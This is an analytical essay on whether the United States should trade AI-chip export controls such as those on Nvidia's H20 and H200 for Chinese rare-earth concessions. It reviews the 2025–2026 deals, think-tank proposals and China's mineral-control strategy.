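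They left out a third possibility, that the danger was real but outweighed by what the United States got for accepting it. The system under the 2018 act includes some weighing of this kind, as Bonnie Jenkins, a former under secretary of state for arms control, accepts in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026), an essay for the newsletter The Steady State. A sale therefore suggests that officials will accept the danger in exchange for something else, but it does not prove that they invented it.

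Krishnamoorthi objected to this in August 2025, when the White House confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China. He warned that China and America's allies would conclude that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee" (Fortune, 2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said in a statement that the deal would give the government an incentive to license technology that improves China's AI (Axios, 2025).

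Once controls are open to negotiation, the rival asks for more. Geoffrey Gertz and Thomas Krueger, writing in Just Security in October 2025, expected Chinese negotiators to press for further relaxation now that the United States had agreed to discuss export controls. *How to Implement an Operation Warp Speed for Rare Earths* (Institute for Progress, 2025) went further, arguing that American willingness to bargain had increased China's incentive to retaliate. It said the United States may have emboldened China by restricting chip-design software in the spring and then lifting the restriction during the talks.

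When the United States trades away a control, allies may also doubt that the next one they are asked to copy will last, and they may question its purpose. According to Gertz and Krueger, European and Asian governments already suspected that some American controls served commercial ends. Kate Koren and three colleagues, writing for CSIS, think bartering makes this suspicion reasonable, because American proposals then look short-lived and aimed at economic gain.

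Companies have to make similar guesses. In a November 2025 letter released by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025), eight Democratic senators complained that the sudden suspension of the Affiliates Rule made it hard for firms to plan. Exporters had to start checking who owned their customers, and then the requirement was suspended for a year. The senators added that affiliates could use the year to restructure so that the rule would cover fewer of them if it returned. If the United States might gain leverage in a future dispute by cutting off even products that nobody considers dangerous, foreign buyers have a reason to buy them elsewhere.

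Trading one control can also make it harder for officials to impose others that nobody meant to trade. Because export controls were part of the Busan bargain, the United States effectively paused every new one that might affect China, according to the CSIS paper. That was no longer quite true after BIS issued the remote-access rule in November 2026. But the risk remains, because Chinese officials regard any new control as a breach of the truce, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

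The case for a general rule against trading security controls depends on predictions about how China, allies and companies will behave. Readers can check the charge of inconsistency against what Lutnick, Bessent and Kessler said, but an inconsistent government might still have made a good deal.

The case also relies on history, which supports it less than its proponents suggest. Senator Chuck Schumer said in September 2026 that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A White House spokesman answered that the administration had put in place the most rigorous controls in modern history. Biden officials did describe their controls as off the table, but CSIS's *London Calling* notes that they never held such wide-ranging negotiations with China. They also did not face a near-shutdown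 of rare-earth exports. Their refusal to trade controls reflects what they believed, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have kept refusing under the pressure of 2025.

### Three versions of the rule

The CSIS paper, Gertz and Krueger, and the Institute for Progress all object to trading away security controls, but they favor different policies.

The CSIS paper argues that the United States should stop using export controls as leverage entirely. It recommends keeping narrow controls on items with military uses, testing them against an analysis of economic costs, and applying them with small groups of allies that can act faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement, where new controls take three years on average. It objects even to controls that were always meant to be traded away, like the one on ethane, because imposing a control for leverage weakens the legitimacy of the others. It also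 argues that American indiscipline gives China licence to behave the same way.

They would still talk to China about export controls, something the four Republicans opposed in 2023. The talks would cover general rules: how each country adds items to its lists, how it adds and removes companies, how it checks who is using a product, and how far its rules apply abroad. Two governments could agree on a procedure for removing companies from a list without either one trading a particular company's removal for a concession.

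Because the Trump administration has already brought controls into trade talks, Gertz and Krueger distinguish foundational controls, which are central to long-term American security and not negotiable, from transactional controls, which a government imposes to gain leverage and can trade away. A foundational control is roughly a denial control that the government has promised not to trade away, and a transactional control is a bargaining control. They want the administration to make clear which controls it will not negotiate over, mainly so that allies know the controls they are asked to copy will last.

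The Institute for Progress and another think tank, Employ America, wrote their report in the weeks between China's October 2025 rare-earth controls and the Busan meeting. They wanted the administration to declare security controls non-negotiable and offer tariff cuts instead. As a fallback, they would accept using controls as leverage only in areas the government has openly marked for that purpose.

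Most of their report covers ways to make China's pressure less effective. China does more than 90 percent of the world's rare-earth processing, and private investors hesitate to build competing plants because prices swing so widely. Since the start of 2020, the price of neodymium oxide, which is used in magnets, has ranged from about $40 to $194 a kilogram. The report therefore proposes government loans, guaranteed purchases, price insurance, joint buying with allies and faster permits. In the worked example above, new supply would correspond to a smaller prize.

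| Version | Controls imposed for leverage | When to relax a security control | What to offer China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | None | When the rival's conduct, the technology or the threat changes | Talks on common rules for using controls |
| Just Security | Tolerable if clearly separate from foundational controls | When the item is widely available, including inside China | Removal of outdated controls |
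| Institute for Progress | Preferably none; otherwise openly labelled | Not in exchange for rare earths | Cuts in tariffs and other trade measures |

### Which relaxations the rule would allow

None of these writers thinks a control must last forever. Jenkins recalls that the government loosened its arms export rules where it thought this appropriate, and says officials should revisit chip controls that are badly drafted or too onerous. Gertz and Krueger suggest removing old controls on some civil nuclear items and machine tools that China can now get elsewhere.

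The objection is to lifting a control for the sake of a trade deal, though people often confuse it with an objection to lifting that particular control. In a letter to Lutnick published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group of national security professionals protested that the H20 chip was powerful and important to China's AI ambitions. If they were right, reopening sales was a mistake even outside a trade deal. Someone who thought the H20 harmless could still object to including it in a deal, because China would learn that controls on other chips might also be negotiable.

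It can be hard to tell why a government lifted a control. Bessent also defended the H20 decision by giving a kind of reason that Gertz and Krueger accept, that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. A group of senators disputed this in a letter from Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), arguing that the H20 gave China capabilities that its own chips could not. Bessent might have been right about Huawei, but people had a reason to doubt him because he had also called the control a negotiating chip.

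The obvious remedy is to publish in advance the test for removing a control, and to apply it to every product on the list whether or not China has asked. Gertz and Krueger propose a review of this sort, but they also say the administration could use the results as a "carrot" in trade talks. That would not harm security, since the items would no longer be sensitive. But Chinese negotiators could still conclude that their pressure got the controls lifted, which might damage the government's reputation.

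A deal can also address the security risk that led to a control. The CSIS paper lists a change in the rival's behaviour among the traditional reasons for adjusting a control, so its rule seems to allow the United States to ease one if, for example, China let inspectors verify that a product was not going to its military.

Rare earths are a harder case, because American weapons makers need them. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks themselves called critical minerals a known vulnerability of the defence industry. A president who gives up a control to get them gains some security as well as losing some. The Institute for Progress would answer that such a trade invites the next cutoff, and that tariff cuts are a safer concession. That answer depends on China accepting tariff cuts alone, but according to the institute's own report, China's chief negotiator had reportedly asked in September 2025 for the removal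 of both tariffs and export controls. New supply would help eventually, but according to the report, it takes months to years to build, and a lawsuit against a mine can add more than two years.

### Whether a government can draw the line

The distinction between foundational and transactional controls works well for the extreme cases. Hardly anyone would call controls on ethane foundational, and few American officials would call the ban on the most advanced AI chips transactional. Most of the controls disputed in 2025 fall in between. BIS justified its restriction on chip-design software by the risk of military use, then lifted it within weeks. When it issued the Affiliates Rule, it called the Entity List a vital tool for national security and said the restrictions had to reach affiliates to be effective. Either the rule was transactional and that explanation was misleading, or it was foundational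 and the government traded it anyway.

The administration now says it keeps national security controls out of trade talks. In September 2026, after the Washington summit, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the talks had not covered the best American chips, which he called "the crown jewels of American technology", according to Reuters' *Details on our trade talks with China to come Monday* (2026). He also said that the American side had taken all export controls "that are national security issues" off the table, as The Korea Times reported. Yet that same week Bessent announced an extension of the truce that keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended. Greer's claim holds only if the rule is not a national security issue, but BIS said it was when it issued the rule. If the government counts only the controls it has refused to trade as security controls, no concession could ever disprove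 the claim.

Gertz and Krueger's remedy is to publish in advance a list of foundational controls that the United States will not negotiate. The list could help China by showing its officials what the United States values most, and they might aim their pressure there. It would also show them that all other controls are negotiable.

Supporters of publication answer the first worry with a good point, that China already knows what matters most. Chinese officials regularly called for the removal of the chip controls after 2022, and in May 2024 they tied progress in AI safety talks to that removal, according to former Biden officials cited by The Korea Times. Secrecy would therefore conceal little from China, and publication would give allies and companies useful information.

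The second worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that if leaving a control off the list invites pressure on it, every official with a favourite control will want it included. A list of nearly everything would bring back the old rule, which would be consistent with the CSIS paper's position. But it would also include controls that a future president will want to trade, and the first such trade would damage the credibility of the whole list. A short list is easier to keep to, but it leaves rules like the one on affiliates exposed to pressure.

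Openly labelling the remaining controls as leverage also creates a legal difficulty, because the 2018 act does not list trade leverage among its purposes. Officials therefore have a reason to describe a control meant for bargaining as a security measure, which is the confusion the label is supposed to prevent.

Finally, a president who publishes a limit can later change it. Senator Elizabeth Warren's answer, as Roll Call reported in September 2026, is that Congress should set AI export policy by law so that the administration cannot settle it in talks with China.

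## The cases for trading controls and for having fewer of them

The Trump administration wants to be free to trade export controls. It treats them as leverage like any other, and sees no reason for a government short of rare earths to leave them unused. The Chinese government and some Western critics object to the old rule for a different reason. They think American controls had lost their credibility before 2025, because successive presidents had stretched them well beyond military uses, and they want the United States to have fewer of them.

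### The case for leverage

The most pressing part of the administration's case is that giving something up now gains time to find other suppliers. Gordon (2025) recounts in *U.S.-China chip war* that China's licensing rules halted parts of American and European industry in the spring of 2025. New mines and processing plants take years to build. Seed Daily reported that after the Busan meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to go "at warp speed over the next one, two years" to escape the "sword" that China held over the United States. According to the Washington Examiner, he also told the Financial Times that Trump and Xi had reached an "equilibrium".

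The argument fits the earlier worked example, since China already had its chokepoint and a firmer American record would not have stopped China from using it. But new supply has to be developed in the time gained. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* expects this to take years, and found that American rare-earth imports had never recovered to their 2024 level, even though China eased its restrictions in November 2025. The two years Bessent gave himself end in late 2027.

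Officials also say they gave up little. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with much less computing power than its best chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it the company's "fourth best" in July 2025, according to Quartz. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called it "a heavily deprecated chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

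The most ambitious claim is that selling the chips helps the United States even if China gives nothing in return. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software used to program them. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and Huawei's alternative is newer and harder to use. A Chinese company that keeps buying Nvidia chips has less reason to switch, and Huawei loses the sales and users it needs to improve. Bessent feared that Huawei would go on to equip other countries in "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

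Nvidia made the same argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that sales to China would "help make the American tech stack the global standard", according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip Business* (2025). He also valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, so he had a large commercial interest in making this argument.

The research firm Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the resulting policy as a "sliding scale". As Huawei's chips improve, the United States lets Nvidia sell better ones, so that Chinese buyers always have a reason to prefer the American product. The Biden administration had instead tried to freeze the permitted level, so that the gap would widen as American chips improved. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer defended the newer approach in May 2026, saying in The Standard's *Chip export controls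 not major topic in China talks* that controls are "fluid" and depend on the threat, on what is for sale worldwide and on "what the Chinese can already do".

On this reasoning, a government can trade the controls on older products and still refuse to discuss those on the newest. This reasoning best explains Greer's statement in September 2026 that security controls were "off the table". The talks he was describing had dealt with ordinary goods. According to Al-Monitor's *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026), the two sides had agreed to leave American farm products and medical devices, and Chinese consumer goods, out of any future trade dispute.

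The administration has kept to its limit on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Nvidia asked for permission to sell China its Blackwell chips, which are newer than anything it may sell there now, and never got it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The limit on less advanced chips loosened within months. In July 2025 Lutnick said the United States would not sell China even Nvidia's second- or third-best chips, but in December Trump approved the H200, which Reuters described as Nvidia's second most powerful in *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), carried by Business Standard. Even before that approval, Bessent had raised the possibility of selling the top chips after a delay, according to the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*.

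### What the H20 bought

If allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China was a concession, the United States should have received something in return. It restricted the chip on 9 April 2025, the same day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. It told Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future".

Bessent's statements about the H20 changed between June and August. On 11 June, just after the London talks, a senator asked him whether the administration was trading chips for rare earths. He answered that there was "no quid pro quo" and offered the H20 restriction as proof that controls were getting tighter, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). He called the H20 "a very upper-end chip". Five weeks later he said the restriction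 had been a negotiating chip in Geneva and London. By August he described the H20 as "four, five, six levels down the chip stack" and said it raised "no national security concerns", as Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025) reported.

China's account contradicts the claim that the sale was part of a bargain. Lutnick's remark about the magnets, carried by GDN Online, had tied the H20 to rare earths. On 18 July the Chinese commerce ministry answered that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and had since "taken the initiative" to approve the H20. This wording comes from a translation in the newsletter Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), and the official English version in China Daily's *China urges US to remove more trade restrictions following Nvidia chip nod* (2025) is nearly the same.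 Another newsletter, Geopolitechs, took the statement to mean that the London deal had covered chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engines but not the H20.

The dates fit the Chinese version fairly well. Huang met Trump on 10 July, and Nvidia announced four days later that the government had promised it licences. The exchange agreed in London was already under way by then, so Huang's lobbying explains the decision at least as well as the magnets do. But the ministry's denial is not strong evidence, because agreeing that the H20 was part of the deal would have meant that China owed something for it. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in an article that The Korea Times republished, said that neither government will acknowledge progress on these issues, because its critics at home might see a concession. Bessent's summary, that everything was "part of a mosaic", is vague enough to fit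 both accounts.

If the ministry was telling the truth, the United States gave up a control and got no commitment in return that it could later hold China to. Chinese officials would also have had evidence that an American company could get a chip control lifted, but no evidence that withholding rare earths could.

But everyone else had heard American officials say that pressure had worked. Responding to that account, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make these controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". The administration may therefore have gained a reputation for trading away the H20 control without having done so.

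Beijing's next steps suggest that it did not much want the chip, or at least did not want to appear eager for it. Regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 carried security risks, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia stopped production with about 700,000 chips sitting idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Bessent took the resistance as a sign that China feared Nvidia would become the standard there. That may be so, but by this reasoning both Chinese purchases and Chinese refusals would show that the policy was working.

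### Charging for a licence

In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales in exchange for the licences. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that might spread to other industries. Nvidia expected H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion that quarter if the remaining obstacles went away, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million.

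The arrangement raises two legal problems, according to Just Security. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, and the 2018 act that underlies the controls bars the government from charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. A government lawyer could reply that the companies agreed to pay, and that a share of revenue is neither a tax nor a processing fee. That reply is not very persuasive when a company cannot make the sale without agreeing. But the companies with the clearest reason to sue are the ones that accepted the terms. Two weeks after Trump confirmed the deal, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had still not published a regulation implementing it.

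Fees are not objectionable in themselves. The State Department charges arms exporters to register, and Gertz and Krueger propose in Just Security that Congress authorise a similar fee for dual-use goods, with the money going towards faster licensing. A fixed fee of this kind funds the review whatever the outcome, whereas the government receives a share of revenue only if it approves the sale, and receives more as more chips go to China. Revenue sharing therefore gives officials a financial reason to find that a chip is safe.

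The administration collected its money differently for the H200. Manufacturers make the chip in Taiwan, and under the new terms it must pass through the United States for testing before going to China. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chip enters the United States. The legal reason for this detour is stronger than the logistical one, because it turns a charge on exports into a duty on imports, which the Constitution allows, though a court might still examine the duty's purpose.

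### The H200 and Beijing's limits

Allowing sales of the H200 was a much larger step, because the chip is roughly six times as powerful as the H20 and American rules had barred it from China. Trump announced in December 2025, after his meeting with Xi in Busan, that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, a BIS rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026), which also lists the conditions.

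| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| American approval | July 2025, three months after the restriction | December 2025, with a formal rule in January 2026 |
| Charge | 15% of revenue | 25% tariff on entering the United States for testing |
| Main conditions | Agreement to share revenue | Approved and screened buyers; shipments to China no more than half of those to American customers; no loss of supply to Americans |
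| Beijing's response | Discouraged purchases, citing security | Allowed limited purchases and withheld approval for large imports |
| Outcome | Nvidia stopped production in August 2025 | Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping |

The United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips by mid-May 2026. Greer called the purchases a "sovereign decision" for China. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told companies they might buy limited quantities for training AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all. Several large internet companies eventually got about 10,000 each. In November, around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

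On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* noted that she gave no reason. China's import limits may have played a part, as may American pressure. BIS had issued its remote-access rule a day earlier, and Huang had just resigned over personal conduct that drew scrutiny to Nvidia's business in China. He returned within two weeks. In December Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the company was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

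All this counts against the claim that sales keep China dependent, but does not refute it. Chinese companies clearly want the chips. In October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial Chinese market, roughly three times the price a year before. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product that American rules allow, at a list price of over $35 billion. Lutnick was right about the developers, but the Chinese government decides what enters the country, and it sees the dependence he wanted as a danger.

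Rhodium Group raised the most serious objection to this approach in July 2025. If the United States permits exports of better chips whenever Chinese chips improve, then by supporting Huawei, China gets both better domestic chips and looser American limits. In the meantime, Chinese companies can buy Nvidia products and still prepare to do without them, as they have learned to do after three years of American restrictions. Rhodium noted that Huawei was reportedly working on software to let programs written for CUDA run on its own chips, which would make leaving Nvidia much easier.

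Older chips are also a bigger concession than their place in Nvidia's catalogue suggests. The H20 is poorly suited to training large models, but its large memory makes it good at inference, which means running a trained model. China needs a great deal of inference to spread AI through its factories and services. At a briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, one speaker argued that China was getting a capability it could not make for itself and probably would not be able to make for several years.

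The administration's position is reasonable as a defence of buying time, but that defence does not depend on the chips. The United States could have traded newly imposed controls for rare-earth licences in London without including the H20. Including chips makes sense only if China values them enough to give something in return, and so far Beijing has denied asking for one chip and rationed the other.

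### Beijing's view of American controls

The Chinese government argues that it owes nothing when a control is lifted, because the controls are themselves a form of coercion and lifting them corrects a wrong. When BIS issued the remote-access rule in November 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also objected that the rule interfered with trade between China and other countries, since it restricts what companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia can buy. The commerce ministry made the same argument in its statement on the H20, which urged the United States to keep removing restrictions and to "correct these erroneous practices".

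A government that holds this view can hardly thank the United States for the H20, which is another reason to be cautious about its denial. But the view has become easier to defend since 2025. Chinese officials had long called security a pretext, and then the American treasury secretary described a security control as a negotiating chip. If the controls were never really about security, the bargaining only revealed their purpose and did not damage their credibility.

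China's own conduct is the best answer to this. It restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a political dispute in 2010, years before the United States restricted advanced chips. In its controls of October 2025, China claimed authority over goods made abroad, the same "long-arm jurisdiction" that Guo condemned a year later. Even the commerce ministry's H20 statement described the London measures as an exchange in which China approved export licences and the United States lifted restrictions.

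This makes it unlikely that China would stop using its own controls as leverage if the United States withdrew the measures Beijing objects to, but it doesn't prove that American controls are about security.

### The Western case for fewer controls

Western critics of broad controls accept that some are necessary but object that the United States kept widening them while the reasons changed. Dan Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a 2025 article in a New York University law journal, observes that chip controls on China barely existed a decade ago and now cover nearly all trade in the most advanced chip technology.

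The earliest measures punished specific conduct. The United States put ZTE on the Entity List in 2016 for sending American goods to Iran, and gave a similar reason for listing Huawei in 2019. In August 2020 it extended the Huawei restrictions to foreign-made goods that used American technology. That December it listed the chipmaker SMIC to keep it from producing advanced chips, because China's armed forces might benefit. The October 2022 rules applied to China as a whole and amounted to an embargo on the technology for making advanced chips. By December 2024 the United States was claiming authority over some foreign chipmaking equipment if it contained any American content.

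The stated purpose of the controls also grew. Gertz and Krueger describe how the case against Huawei shifted from Iran to the risk of spying through telecoms networks, and the case for the chip controls from military modernisation towards winning a race in AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy, with the explicit aim of keeping leading AI capabilities in the United States. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, who later insisted that chip controls were not negotiable, said that export controls could be "more than just a preventative tool" and could "impose costs on adversaries".

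Wider purposes make it harder to say when a control should end. A company restricted for breaking sanctions can stop breaking them, but if the purpose is to preserve a technological lead, China has nothing comparable to offer short of giving up its own progress. The control then gives China a strong reason to build substitutes while giving it no reason to change its behaviour. Foreign governments and companies also cannot easily distinguish such a control from industrial policy.

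Daniel Bob, a former congressional adviser on Asia, adds that the controls have achieved too little for what they cost. In RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China*, he argues that Chinese companies stockpiled chips, bought others through intermediaries and learned to train models with less computing power. The controls were supposed to give American industry time to advance, but the government was slow to pay out the $52 billion in semiconductor funding that Congress had approved, and some new factories will not open until 2028 or later. He would keep controls on advanced lithography, on specific military uses and on AI systems "with direct battlefield relevance", and drop blanket commercial bans.

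Nvidia's recent results weaken part of this case. Bob warned that losing Chinese customers would leave American companies with less to spend on research, and analysts had put China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at 20 to 25 percent before the 2022 rules. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, yet its total revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. The warning may apply better to makers of chip equipment such as the Dutch company ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

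A deeper difficulty is that advanced chips have no separate military version. The same processor can run a shopping assistant or help design a weapon, and China's policy is to remove barriers between its civilian and defence industries. Gertz and Krueger conclude that the United States could not slow China's military modernisation without also slowing its civilian technology. If they are right, much of the widening of controls resulted from the technology itself and from Chinese policy, and a rule limited to clear military uses would let through most of the chips that matter.

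The critics also describe a different loss of credibility from the one that followed the bargaining. Credibility can mean that people believe the reason given for a control or that they expect the control to last. Broad controls with shifting purposes damaged belief in the reasons but did much less to suggest that the United States would lift them. Between October 2022 and April 2025, Chinese officials repeatedly demanded their removal, and the Biden administration kept adding more. Chinese companies invested in substitutes partly because they expected the restrictions to stay.

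Having fewer controls would therefore mainly make the reasons given for them more credible. Officials could defend each control more easily, and allies would have less cause to suspect a commercial motive. But Bob would keep some controls that China badly wants to escape, including those on advanced lithography. A president under pressure over rare earths would have fewer minor controls to offer, and Chinese negotiators would have more reason to ask for the important ones.

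## What China's mineral controls won and what Beijing did next

Chinese leaders may have concluded from the 2025 deals that withholding minerals works. The deals may also have given China a reason to build more chokepoints. These two claims need separate evidence, because a government can believe that one chokepoint worked and still see no point in paying to build another.

### What moved Washington in 2025

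Trump announced his tariffs on 2 April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths two days later, and the two governments cut tariffs in Geneva on 12 May. Shortages had hardly begun by then, so the order of events alone doesn't show that minerals forced an American retreat. China's total rare-earth exports were 4.8 percent higher in April than a year earlier and fell by 5.7 percent in May, according to *China’s Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Those totals include elements that China had not restricted, so exports of the seven restricted ones may have fallen more sharply.

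The tariffs explain the Geneva truce better than the mineral controls do. In Pekingnology's *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026), a translated interview, Wu, a leading America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that the American side moved to de-escalate less than two weeks after the April tariff increases. That was before carmakers began closing plants. Wu nonetheless gives rare earths much of the credit for China's success in 2025, and the prospect of shortages may still have mattered. Hass (2025), in *China Projects Confidence in the Face of Trump’s Tariff Storm*, reports that Beijing held firm partly because it was confident that the United States had not stockpiled rare-earth magnets.

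Shortages were already disrupting carmakers by the time of the London talks in June. In *China's Bureaucratic Playbook for Critical Minerals*, written for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Chou recounts that Ford shut its Chicago plant for a week in May and that industry officials warned in early June that stocks of some components would last only days. Some carmakers considered shipping American-made motors to China to have the magnets installed there. After the talks, China's approval rate for rare-earth licences rose from 25 to 60 percent, and its June exports were 60.3 percent higher than a year before. RSIS attributes part of that rebound to exporters getting used to the new procedure, but the talks are the obvious explanation for the rest.

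Shortages cannot have been the main cause of Washington's concessions in October, because only three weeks passed between China's new controls and the Busan meeting. Washington was responding to a threat and to its memory of the spring. Trump also wanted a successful summit, and he could present the tariff cut as being in exchange for Chinese action on fentanyl. German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* argues that Beijing had forced a return to an understanding that negotiators had reached in Madrid about six weeks earlier, which would mean that China's escalation mostly restored what it had already secured. CFR's *Trump and Xi Turn Back Clock While China Flexes Its Muscles* argues that China won more, because it got a tariff cut and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and gave nothing meaningful in return.

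The American restrictions that China's mineral controls most clearly reversed were all new. The United States had imposed the software and ethane restrictions only weeks before the London talks, and the Affiliates Rule a month before the Busan talks. The main parts of the 2022 chip controls survived both rounds. Washington dropped the H20 restriction after three months, but Beijing denies having bargained for its removal. Chinese officials therefore had good evidence that mineral controls could reverse a new American measure, but much weaker evidence that they could remove an established one.

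### What Chinese scholars and officials say they learned

Chinese scholars have said fairly openly that they think 2025 showed China's bargaining strength. Liu Dongshu of the City University of Hong Kong told CNN (2025) in June that China felt it had "more bargaining power than it originally expected", and that Beijing had found Trump less tough than he appeared. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, quoted by Hass, said the countermeasures "exerted decisive pressure" that led the administration to lower its tariffs.

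Wu gave the fullest account, in December 2025, to a magazine whose publisher belongs to China's foreign ministry. He said the rare-earth controls had "the effect of a single, decisive move". In his view, Washington had known that China had this option but had assumed that Beijing would not use it so forcefully. He also argued that 2025 showed that vulnerability depends on whether a supplier can be replaced, whereas American officials had thought China was more exposed because it sold more to the United States than it bought. He expects Washington to think harder before it acts against China again.

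These statements are good evidence that influential people in China believe mineral pressure worked, but most of the statements are about tariffs. Wu was answering a question about the tariff war and did not say that American security controls had become negotiable. A Chinese official could agree with everything he said and still expect the United States to keep its ban on the most advanced chips. A scholar speaking to a ministry's magazine also has strong reason to credit the leadership with a victory.

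Chinese officials are unlikely to state the lesson, because the government presents its mineral controls as lawful measures for security and non-proliferation, and using them for leverage would contradict that. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan made a compatible argument that the October 2025 controls were a reciprocal response to the American ownership rule, not an escalation.

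Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Beijing should have learned the opposite. "They've made a real mistake," he said in November 2025, arguing that China had alerted everyone to the danger, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth blackmail backfires, strengthening global resolve against China's economic coercion*. He attributed China's suspension of the October controls to alarm at the global backlash. But Bessent had just negotiated the truce and had reason to describe it this way, and the United States had suspended one of its own controls in exchange. His argument that China warned buyers is stronger, though it depends on how quickly they can find other suppliers.

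### A weapon built before the bargains

China had most of its tools before Washington traded anything. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) traces them to a 1986 law that put all the country's mineral resources under state ownership. In 2016 a national plan listed "strategic minerals", including several that China had in surplus, such as rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The commerce ministry drafted an export control law in 2017, and China adopted it in October 2020. The law allowed enforcement abroad and retaliation against countries that "abuse" export controls.

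China then began requiring export licences for specific minerals, starting with gallium and germanium in the summer of 2023, followed by graphite later that year and antimony in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials used these licences partly to learn who bought what and how much a restriction would hurt. On 3 December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

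The December ban weakens the case for blaming the bargains of 2025. Biden officials had refused to negotiate over chip controls, and China used its minerals against them anyway, as the earlier worked example would predict for a chokepoint that already exists. *Rocks vs. Chips*, published in February 2025, before the first deal, predicted further Chinese restrictions, probably including rare earths. This outside forecast proved right without assuming any American concession, which suggests that the April controls did not depend on one.

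Hass, of the Brookings Institution, held closed-door meetings in China in April and June 2025 and drew from them five principles behind Beijing's response. One was to strike the United States where it is vulnerable and remind it who controls the chokepoints. Hass says China had built the necessary legal tools over the previous five years because it expected such a confrontation.

China's long preparation explains its April controls better than its October ones. Its first controls on gallium and germanium covered niche metals, and its outright ban applied to only one country. In October 2025 it raised the number of restricted rare earths to twelve and extended its controls to foreign-made goods. This expansion came four months after the London talks, so China's success there may have encouraged it. But it also came ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which China partly copied, and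 the regulations China used to control goods made abroad dated from 2024. The October expansion is the most likely case of China learning from a concession, but even there imitation and retaliation would explain much of what it did.

Beijing may have learned more from the American controls than from their removal. When the United States briefly restricted chip-design software in 2025, China shifted funding to its own software companies. Chinese buyers had seen that they could lose access to the software again, and CSIS found that the urgency behind this shift continued after the restriction ended.

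### New rules and new targets during the truce

China suspended its October controls after Busan but kept adding to its legal powers. In April 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, issued two sets of regulations within a week.

Article 15 of the 7 April supply-chain regulations, as translated in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026), lets the Chinese government investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal transactions with Chinese partners and causes, or threatens to cause, substantial harm to China's supply chains. The government may then bar the company from trading with China or restrict its investments there. Article 14 allows similar measures against foreign governments that discriminate against China. A justice ministry official said that other countries had passed similar laws and China needed to fill a gap.

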